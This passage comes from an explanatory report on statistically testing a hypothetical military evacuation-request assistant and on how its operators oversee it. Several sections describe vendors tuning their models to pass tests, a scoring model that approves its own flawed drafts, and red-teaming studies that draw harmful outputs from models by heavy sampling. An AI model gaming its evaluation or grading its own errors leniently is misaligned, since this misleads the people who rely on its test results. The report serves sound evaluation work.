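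Tests by the vendor can be more relevant, and the vendor may know where its model is weak. But a vendor that chooses the questions, settings and number of attempts has many chances to get a good result without cheating. Suppose it tries 20 versions of the evacuation assistant's standing instructions on the same 200 reports. Every version has a true failure rate of 5 percent, so each should fail on about ten reports. If the failures in different versions were unrelated, the best version would fail on only about five, by luck. On 200 new reports, that version should fail on about ten.

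Vendors also do not have to publish poor results. The organisers of the civilian ChatGPT exercise contrasted their open data with industry-sponsored red teaming, whose results companies can keep private. A program office should use the vendor's results to look for weaknesses, but base the acceptance decision on cases the vendor has never seen.

### How much testing the purchase allows

Chandrasekaran and colleagues surveyed academic literature and industry practice to help government buyers decide what to test. They did not run experiments of their own. Their starting point is how much of the model the testers can examine and how often they can test it, which they illustrate with three purchases:

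- A department has a model developed for it to find names and relationships in financial records. It has the training data and weights, and can test continuously.
- A department fine-tunes another organisation's model to fill in internal documents. It lacks the original training data but can test after each retraining, every six months.
- An agency buys small drones that search disaster sites. A language model inside each drone turns an operator's text messages, mostly transcribed from speech, into flight commands. The agency knows nothing about the model and can only test the drones before a large purchase.

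The evacuation assistant most resembles the drone, because speech reaches the model as a transcript and the supplier keeps the model secret. For the drone, the researchers would test whether the model extracts both the direction and the distance from an instruction such as "turn left after 50 feet". They would also test its speed, how it handles dialects and jargon, and whether it rejects dangerous orders and asks about ambiguous ones.

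The general test plan covers three capabilities (understanding, reasoning and generation) and 11 qualities, including reliability, robustness, privacy and safety. Testers give priority to those that matter for the mission. The plan works well as a checklist, since a team that concentrates on accuracy might forget to test what happens when 40 reports arrive together. The benchmarks listed for each capability are less helpful for acceptance, because a model's score at finding names in news articles is poor evidence that it can find a landing site in a radio call.

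In slides that accompanied the paper, Lanus, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) recommend tests for specific operational contexts, measures more detailed than an average, a systematic process, and research on whole systems and on testing after deployment. The paper identifies the lack of a standard measure of test adequacy as a major gap. A program office therefore can't use it to determine how many situations are enough or what score should count as a pass.

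### Scoring by experts, rules and models

Before testing starts, the headquarters needs a scoring guide that defines each kind of harmful error. The guide should settle, for example, whether "cables" is an acceptable substitute for "power lines". If people decided such cases after seeing the results, they could be tempted to excuse the assistant's errors.

Medics and pilots are the best judges of most drafts, but they are slow and don't always agree. Suppose two medics each mark 20 of the same 200 casualties as urgent but agree on only ten of them. They have given the same answer for 180 casualties, or 90 percent, which sounds good. But if each had marked 10 percent as urgent at random, they would still have agreed 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

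kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, the medics' agreement is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The medics need a clearer guide before anyone uses their marks to judge the assistant. The cases they disagree on should stay in the test set, because those are probably also the hardest for the assistant. A third medic can decide them, or the guide can list both priorities as correct.

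Rules are fast and consistent, and they suit fields with exact answers. A short program can compare every digit of a grid reference. Rules are unreliable for free text. For example, a rule that searches for "power lines" would pass a draft that says "no power lines".

Automatic similarity measures have the same weakness. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list several, including ROUGE, whose simplest version counts how many words of a reference text appear in the output. If the reference is "Enemy troops not seen near landing site", a draft that omits "not" reverses the meaning but still matches six of the seven words, while the correct paraphrase "No hostile forces spotted around the pickup point" matches none.

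A second language model can score free text by comparing each draft with the transcript and answering fixed questions, such as whether the draft includes a hazard that the caller did not mention. Without a scoring model, an expert would need 240 hours to read the 7,200 drafts from the triple design at two minutes each. But the scoring model can misread a draft, and its answers can change with its prompt. If the same model wrote the drafts, the flaw that produced a false statement may also lead it to score that statement as correct. Using a different model reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Testers should keep the scoring model's version and instructions fixed, or they won't be able to tell whether a change in scores comes from the assistant or the scorer.

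### How a scorer's mistakes distort the failure rate

To measure a scorer's error, experts mark a sample of drafts without seeing its verdicts. The comparison yields a detection rate, which is the share of harmful errors that the scorer flags, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of sound drafts that it flags. The failure rate that the scorer reports is then:

reported rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

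Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a harmful error, and the scorer flags 90 percent of harmful errors and 1 percent of sound drafts. It will report about 10.9 failures per 1,000 drafts, 11 times the true rate. If the assistant's rate of harmful errors doubled, the reported figure would rise only to 11.8, and testers could easily dismiss the difference as chance. A lenient scorer that raised no false alarms but missed half the harmful errors would instead report 0.5 failures per 1,000, half the true rate.

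In principle, testers can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This works poorly when failures are rare. If the scorer flagged five of 500 sound drafts, its measured false alarm rate would be 1 percent, but the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3 percent. Even using 1.1 percent instead of 1.0 in the example would make the estimated true rate negative.

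A better procedure is to use the scorer as a filter and have experts read every draft it flags. If ten of 10,000 drafts contained a harmful error, the scorer would flag about 109 drafts, nine of them correctly. The experts would read those drafts, about 1 percent of the total, and remove the 100 false alarms.

They would still not see the error that the scorer missed. Reading 500 randomly chosen unflagged drafts would give them only about a 5 percent chance of finding it. Testers can instead plant errors in sound drafts, for example by swapping two digits, deleting a hazard or removing a "not". If the scorer flags 180 of 200 planted errors, its detection rate is about 90 percent, and dividing the nine confirmed errors by 0.9 gives an estimate of ten errors in total.

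Planted errors may be easier to detect than the assistant's own, so the true number of errors could be higher. Testers should add any real errors from earlier trials and calculate the detection rate separately for each kind of error, because a scorer that catches every swapped digit may still approve "site clear" when the caller never mentioned the site.

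## How many trials are enough

Suppose the hypothetical evacuation assistant drafts requests from 300 different reports, and the medics and pilots who check the drafts find no harmful errors. The assistant may still make a harmful error once in 200 reports, or once in 2,000. A test with no errors rules out only error rates above a certain level, and that level falls as the number of trials increases.

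### The zero-failure rule

If each draft has a probability p of containing a harmful error, and the drafts fail independently of one another, the chance that n drafts are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want 95 percent confidence, which means that an assistant with an error rate of p or worse would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. They need the smallest n that makes (1 − p)ⁿ no more than 0.05:

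n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a rate of 1 in 100, the formula gives 298.1, so the test needs 299 drafts. For small rates, the required number is close to 3/p.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one permitted failure | Harmful errors at that rate, with 500 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | Five a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 | One every two days |
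| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 | One every 20 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million | One every five and a half years |

The numbers for one permitted failure come from adding the chance of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none. Permitting one failure requires more trials, but it makes a good product less likely to fail the test. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 74 percent chance of passing the 2,995-draft test, which permits no failures, and a 92 percent chance of passing the 4,740-draft test, which permits one.

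Before the test starts, the program must decide how many failures to permit. Suppose it plans 299 trials with no failures permitted, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 trials. An assistant with an error rate of 1 in 100 would have a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports that practitioners commonly recommend test suites of 10 to 50 cases to cover edge cases and failure modes. Such a suite can expose faults, but even if the cases were a random sample of real use, passing all 50 cases would rule out only error rates above 5.8 percent.

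The invented fielding plan for the assistant has a similar weakness. In its limited stage, a second checker must find no harmful error in about 1,000 approved requests. That result would show an error rate below 1 in 334, but operators working by hand send a wrong request only once in 2,000 reports. To show that assisted requests are at least as accurate, the program would need 5,990 requests with no harmful error, which would take about 120 days at a single desk.

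### Why ten runs of one prompt are not ten trials

The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of one prompt usually aren't independent. If a report misleads the assistant in the first of ten runs, it may do so in the other nine, so those nine reveal little about how the assistant would handle other reports.

Statisticians describe this with a within-prompt correlation, ρ. It is 0 if a repeat is as informative as a new prompt, and 1 if every run of a prompt has the same result. With m runs of each prompt, the number of independent trials that the test is worth is approximately:

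effective trials = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose testers run 300 prompts ten times each, and ρ is 0.5. The 3,000 runs then give as much information as about 545 independent trials (3,000 / 5.5). If every draft were sound, the test would rule out error rates above about 1 in 180, whereas 3,000 independent trials would rule out rates above 1 in 1,000.

Testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because there is nothing to correlate. They can use a value from an earlier test that had failures, or they can count each prompt once, however many times they ran it. Counting each prompt once won't overstate the evidence, whatever the correlation. The 300 prompts then support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100.

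The same problem arises when drafts share a situation, an actor or a recorded battle. If testers chose 24 situations at random and collected 50 drafts for each, a correlation of 0.1 within situations would make the 1,200 drafts only as informative as about 200 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing model evaluations, credits Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with the statistical methods for handling such groups. *evalci* reports that the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in an average, can be more than three times as large once the analysis allows for repeats, and a threefold increase is equivalent to having one ninth as many trials.

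Repeating a prompt is still the only way to measure how often a model fails on it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five small open models 313 harmful requests, including one for a phishing email seeking banking details. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74 percent of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

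An automated judge scored the answers, and counts of this kind are very sensitive to its mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63 percent of the requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. Testers of the evacuation assistant should still run many trials of the most dangerous reports, such as one describing a landing site beside a minefield.

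### The worst category and a changed profile

A random sample of 2,995 reports would include only about 60 with five or more casualties, the group that accounted for most of the errors in the invented operational profile. If all 60 drafts were free of errors, the test would show only that the error rate for that group is below about 5 percent. With a true error rate of 3 percent, all 60 would still be free of errors 16 percent of the time.

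The acceptance official should therefore see a limit for each category beside the average. With 299 clean drafts in each of the four casualty groups, testers could claim a rate below 1 in 100 for any one group with 95 percent confidence. But each claim carries a 5 percent risk of being wrong, so the risk of at least one wrong claim among the four could be as high as 20 percent. To be 95 percent confident in all four claims together, testers can reduce each risk to 1.25 percent, which requires 437 clean drafts per group, or 1,748 in total.

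The limit for the worst category also has the advantage of holding when the mix of reports changes. If every category has an error rate below 1 in 100, so does any mixture of them. A limit on the average might not hold, because the average rises with the share of large-casualty reports.

Neither limit covers situations that the tests left out. If a share s of the reports in service are of an untested kind, and the error rate for the rest is below p, the overall error rate could be as high as (1 − s) × p + s. With p at 1 in 1,000 and s at 1 percent, that is 1.1 percent, or 11 times p. This worst case assumes that the assistant fails on every untested report, and the test provides no evidence against that.

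*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same point about conventional programs. It says that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly between sites. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. A headquarters that moves from desert to mountains therefore needs new trials, at least in the categories that the move affects.

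### Stopping early

A fixed-length test wastes effort on a plainly bad assistant and tempts a program to try again after a failure. An assistant with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 40 percent chance of passing the 2,995-draft test within ten attempts if the program repeated it on new reports after each failure without changing the assistant.

Sequential tests let testers check the result after every draft and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains one modern version as a gambler betting against a hypothesis. The game is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

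For the evacuation assistant, the hypothesis could be that the error rate is 1 in 1,000 or worse. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Each sound draft multiplies the gambler's money by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, because a sound draft is slightly more likely at 1 in 10,000 than at 1 in 1,000. Each harmful error divides the money by ten, because an error is ten times less likely at the lower rate.

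*CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models sequentially, follows the standard rule for such bets and rejects the hypothesis once the winnings reach 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of rejecting it wrongly. With α at 5 percent, the gambler needs 20 dollars. An unbroken run of 3,327 sound drafts would be enough, and each harmful error would add about 2,560 drafts to the test. In exchange for being able to stop at any time, the program needs about 330 more drafts than the fixed test requires.

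The program can also stop and refuse the assistant if the gambler's money falls to five cents. Two harmful errors within roughly the first 1,800 drafts would cause this. An assistant that makes a harmful error once in 100 drafts would make its second after 200 drafts on average, so the medics would have thousands fewer drafts to read. An assistant with a true harmful error rate of 1 in 10,000 would have at most a 5 percent chance of refusal.

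*Adaptive auditing* controls the chance of a false alarm even when the auditor chooses each case based on earlier results. This suits the deliberate search for failures that the Pentagon's guidebook recommends, but testers still need a random sample to estimate a rate.

### Earlier evidence and optimistic priors

The probability that the error rate is below the limit depends partly on what testers knew before the test. The "95 percent confidence" in the zero-failure rule is therefore not a 95 percent probability that the error rate is below the limit, though many people read it that way. Bayesian methods include the testers' earlier knowledge as a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each error rate seemed before the test.

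If testers start by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then after n clean drafts the probability that the rate is below p is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, which is almost the same as the zero-failure rule. The chance that the next m drafts will all be clean is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After 2,995 clean drafts, the evacuation headquarters would have an 86 percent chance of a day without a harmful error in a draft, but only a 17 percent chance of a month without one. Littlewood and Strigini derived a similar result for continuous operation. After any period without failure, an observer with no other information has a 50:50 chance of seeing another failure-free period as long.

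Earlier evidence can shorten the test. If the program already had 2,000 clean drafts from the same assistant under the same conditions, it would need 994 more clean drafts to reach 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the supplier had retrained the model in the meantime, those 2,000 drafts might count for much less, and no formula determines how much less.

If the prior is too optimistic, the conclusion drawn from a test can come almost entirely from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of running for another million. In one of their examples, they calculate that the observer must have given the system a 46 percent chance of surviving a million hours before the test began. The test barely changed that belief, but the conclusion would look like a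 test result in a report.

One safeguard is to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports and to calculate with the least favourable prior that agrees with them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use this approach, called conservative Bayesian inference. In their baseline example, an assessor is 75 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the tests are independent, the least favourable prior puts the other 25 percent right at the limit. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence is:

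0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ / (0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.9999ⁿ)

This reaches 95 percent after about 20,500 tests without a failure, compared with 29,956 under the zero-failure rule. The assessor's belief therefore reduces the number of tests needed by about a third, and a reviewer can see exactly which belief to challenge. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends the method to the probability that software will run without failure.

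Salako and Zhao also found that a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. The tests may be unrepresentatively easy, or the checkers may be missing failures, and both explanations become more plausible as successes accumulate. The effect disappears if the assessor allows that the software might have no faults. Salako and Zhao allow this for a simple nuclear protection system but not for self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning. A fault-free language model would be equally hard to defend as a possibility. After thousands of drafts with no reported errors, testers can plant some to see whether the checkers still catch them.

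### Rates that no test can reach

Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to measure such a rate. For a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

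The two NASA researchers then examined ways to avoid the wait, such as fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, programmers removed six faults from a program, and its failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. On that trend, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

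Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, the voted system would fail about once in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In one experiment, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To measure the joint failures directly, testers would have to run the voted system for as long as they would have had to run a single program.

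Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion after considering more kinds of evidence. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also doubted that a developer's record could make up for what testing can't show. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave a one in 12 chance that the next project will fail. Combining tests, track record and mathematical proof supports a stronger claim than any of them alone, but they judged that this claim still falls well short of what the most critical systems require.

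### Replies to the argument

Some engineers accept the mathematics and conclude that they shouldn't assign failure rates to software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes avionics guidance that omits advice on models for predicting software reliability because the available ones gave no results "in which confidence can be placed". Developers instead follow prescribed practices, such as the coverage rules in DO-178C, and certifiers judge whether they did. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that this doesn't settle the dispute, because to decide which practices give better assurance, somebody has to estimate how often software that meets them will cause accidents.

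Faster computers have weakened part of the 1993 argument. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days.

The evacuation assistant fits this exception well. If it took five seconds to write a draft, 20 copies could produce 3 million drafts in nine days. But actors would need 50,000 hours to record 3 million different one-minute reports, and experts would need 100,000 hours to read the drafts at two minutes each. Artificial reports and automatic scoring would remove most of that labour, but they would raise new doubts about whether the reports are realistic and the scores correct. Littlewood and Strigini expected this shift in their 2011 article, where they wrote that once testing is easy, confidence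 depends on whether the test equipment and the judgement of each result are trustworthy.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* instead describes a design that can support high confidence with evidence engineers can realistically collect. The design pairs a complex channel with one simple enough that it may have no faults. The failure rate engineers can claim for the pair is the complex channel's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. If the assistant garbled one grid reference in 1,000, and engineers were 90 percent sure that a short digit-checking program was perfect, they could claim a rate of 1 in 10,000. The claim would cover only the errors that the program was supposed to catch.

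Both pairs of researchers also accepted that a system may not need such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing what surrounds the software so that lives don't depend on it being near-perfect, and noted that British nuclear guidelines never credited safety-critical software with a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands. In 2011 they added that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

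A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough for a drafting assistant if a competent operator checks its drafts, and a few thousand trials can demonstrate that rate. If a program wants to remove the operator and therefore needs a rate of 1 in a million, testing on realistic reports is unlikely to justify the change.

### Forecasting rare failures

Some AI researchers try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) first measures the probability that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. Most of the risk in service often comes from the few prompts most likely to trigger the behaviour, so the paper then studies how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

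The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit that line and extend it.

Suppose, for example, that the worst 1 percent of prompts fail in at least 1 in every 1,000 runs, and the worst 0.1 percent fail in at least 1 in every 100. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If the line holds, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then fail in about 5 percent of runs, and the worst in 100,000 in about 13 percent.

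Jones and colleagues tested the method on 2024 Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. For misuse, forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were that close 86 percent of the time. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

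The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the remaining 28 percent were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method relies on only ten prompts, so a different test set can change the line. The researchers never forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. They also assumed that prompts in service would come from the same distribution as those in the test, which would no longer be true if an enemy studied the assistant.

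Most of their experiments also measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings. Angell and colleagues removed this limitation with importance sampling. They altered the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If the altered model answered harmfully in one run out of five, and the original was 2,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the original model's estimated rate would be 1 in 10,000.

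The method matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and could estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a supplier may refuse. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change a prompt's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

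*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of a dangerous output using only the model's inputs and outputs. The method generates a set of prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, creates variations of them and repeats. If it keeps one prompt in ten in each of three rounds, and a fifth of the final set crosses the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The researchers tested 12 models with as few as 200 evaluations. For two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they measured only excessively long answers.

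The probabilities apply to artificial prompts that Eshra and colleagues built from another model's vocabulary, and they changed substantially depending on which model was used. The researchers warn against reading them as failure rates in service. They note that OpenAI's simulations of real use have the opposite weakness, because the prompts are realistic but very rare failures hardly ever appear. Their own method also needs a severity score that rises gradually. Answer length does, but when a draft omits "not" from "not clear to land", the earlier drafts give little warning of the error.

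Anyone who relies on such forecasts should check them against known failure rates and treat underestimates differently from overestimates. An underestimate may put a dangerous assistant into service, while an overestimate may lead testers to spend time looking for a fault that hardly ever occurs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

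## Testing the operator, the model and the safeguards together

A few thousand trials can show that an assistant makes a harmful error in fewer than one draft in 1,000, but whether that is safe enough depends on the person who checks the drafts. Approval by a person counts as a safeguard only if testers have measured the catch rate, which is the share of harmful errors that the operator corrects before approving a draft:

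errors that get through = harmful errors in drafts × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a weaker version of the invented evacuation assistant makes harmful errors in 2 percent of drafts, or ten a day. If operators catch 90 percent of them, 0.2 percent of approved requests contain a harmful error, or one a day. If they catch 60 percent, 0.8 percent do, or four a day. A test of the model alone would give the same result in both cases. Operators writing by hand send a wrong request once in 2,000 reports, so they would have to catch 97.5 percent of this version's errors to be as accurate with it as without it.

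Operators can also introduce errors into correct drafts. If they did this to one correct draft in 1,000, they would add a wrong request about every two days.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss something the machine did not flag. An operator commits the first by approving a wrong grid reference and the second by not noticing that the draft leaves out the power lines.

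*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports one of the few experiments with a military sample. In each trial, 236 West Point cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could verify the answer by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for 702 civilians of similar age and education.

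These percentages count every easier trial with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was correct, so they are not catch rates. The share of wrong advice that people followed was roughly twice as high. The cadets were also more accurate in practice rounds, at 77 percent compared with 52 percent for the civilians, so skill may explain part of the difference. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The task did not involve a generative model.

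Cadets changed their answer more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But announcing that a system has passed its acceptance test may also make operators defer to it more, including in situations the test didn't cover.

The effects of time pressure and workload are less consistent than people often assume. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research in which people were especially likely to skip their own checks under a heavy mental load. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), however, describes an experiment in which time pressure did not change how often experts followed wrong advice. Medical experts made 560 assessments, with AI advice, of whether tumour cells exceeded 25 percent of a sample. They reversed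 their own judgement to agree with the AI 67 times, and in 38 of those cases they had been right before. Those 38 cases were about 7 percent of all assessments, and the rate was similar with and without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. The sample was too small for more than descriptive statistics. A test program that counts only how many errors get through could miss an increase in their size, because it would count a pickup point 45 kilometres off the same as one 500 metres off.

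Language models' fluent wording is also a concern. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that their fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and War on the Rocks warns that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may lead military operators to defer too much. A harmful error in the evacuation assistant's draft is formatted as neatly as a correct line.

A more accurate model can also make its operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an update cut the assistant's error rate from 2 to 1 percent but caused the operators' catch rate to fall from 90 to 80 percent, the share of requests with an uncaught error would stay at 0.2 percent.

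Automation bias is not inevitable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four that found no bias had experts do tasks from their own work. A program therefore has to measure how often its own operators catch the model's errors, rather than take a rate from the literature.

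Operators can also cause deaths by making the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Measuring the catch rate

The evacuation headquarters could measure its catch rate by planting known errors in drafts during an exercise. By the zero-failure rule, operators who catch all 29 of 29 planted errors have shown a catch rate above 90 percent with 95 percent confidence, if the trials are independent. The headquarters would learn little about the other nine operators if it gave all 29 errors to the best one, so it has to spread them across desks and shifts.

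Deciding how often errors should appear is harder. With 29 errors among 500 drafts, operators would meet one about every 17 drafts and might stay unusually alert. If errors appeared once in 1,000 drafts, as they might in service, operators would have to read 29,000 drafts to meet 29 errors, which is about 58 days' work for the whole headquarters. As a compromise, the headquarters could plant a few errors a week in live work. Software would replace each planted error before the request reached the dispatcher, even if the operator had approved it. Testers would have to prove that this software works before using it on requests for real casualties.

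Testers should calculate the catch rate separately for each type of error, as with an automated scorer. They should also calculate it for each pace of work, because operators may catch fewer errors when 40 reports arrive in ten minutes.

Screen design also affects the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort. An operators' screen that needs one click to approve a draft and five to change the location therefore discourages corrections.

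*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide before seeing it. The evacuation operator could choose a priority from the transcript before the screen shows the assistant's choice. This would add a few seconds per report, so the exercise should measure both the delay and the improvement. The same research suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. Showing the caller's words beside each field would probably help more than a paragraph from the model justifying its answer.

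### People alone, the model alone, and both

Testers can find out what each part contributes by giving the same reports to operators working by hand, the assistant alone, and operators using the assistant. The first two results don't reliably predict the third, as shown by randomised trials with physicians reviewed in *AI Consilium* (2026). In one trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In another, on patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, AI help improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors using AI again had no automatic advantage over the AI alone.

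The Pentagon has asked industry for equipment to run such comparisons. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence invited proposals for a project named MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes what they wanted:

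- An interface that can connect to any vendor's model, and an engine that runs the tests.
- A scoring system, reports and continuous monitoring.
- Benchmarks specific to government work, with protection against vendors who prepare their models for the test.
- Simulated network failures and automated attacks.
- Screens on which experts can assess workload, usability and mission performance for people alone, AI alone and teams of both.

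The harness would have to run on unclassified, classified and isolated networks. In Military Times, Peck quotes the announcement's question of "whether human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". Proposals were due on 24 March. Neither organisation appears to have publicly announced a winner or a working harness.

A test harness can automate the tests of the model alone, but the other two comparisons need operators' time. Half the operators should start with the assistant and half without it, because if they all worked by hand first, practice or fatigue could account for any difference in their results. No operator should see the same report twice.

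### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force compared people and machines in three 2025 experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Industry and Air Force teams had a week or two to build planning tools with battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during combat.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes DASH 1, in which battle managers worked through a simulated combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the prototypes. Average decision time fell to one-seventh, and the prototypes produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone. The Air Force reported that machine errors were "on par with human error". But everyone used the prototypes second, so practice may explain some of the improvement in speed.

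In DASH 2, seven teams built tools to match weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools answered in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Seventy percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that figure above 90 percent.

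Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the series, was more cautious. He said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the machines generated ten plans in about eight seconds while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all the machines' plans would have worked. The mistakes were subtle. A plan might choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, he told The War Zone in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He blamed the short development time and said people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

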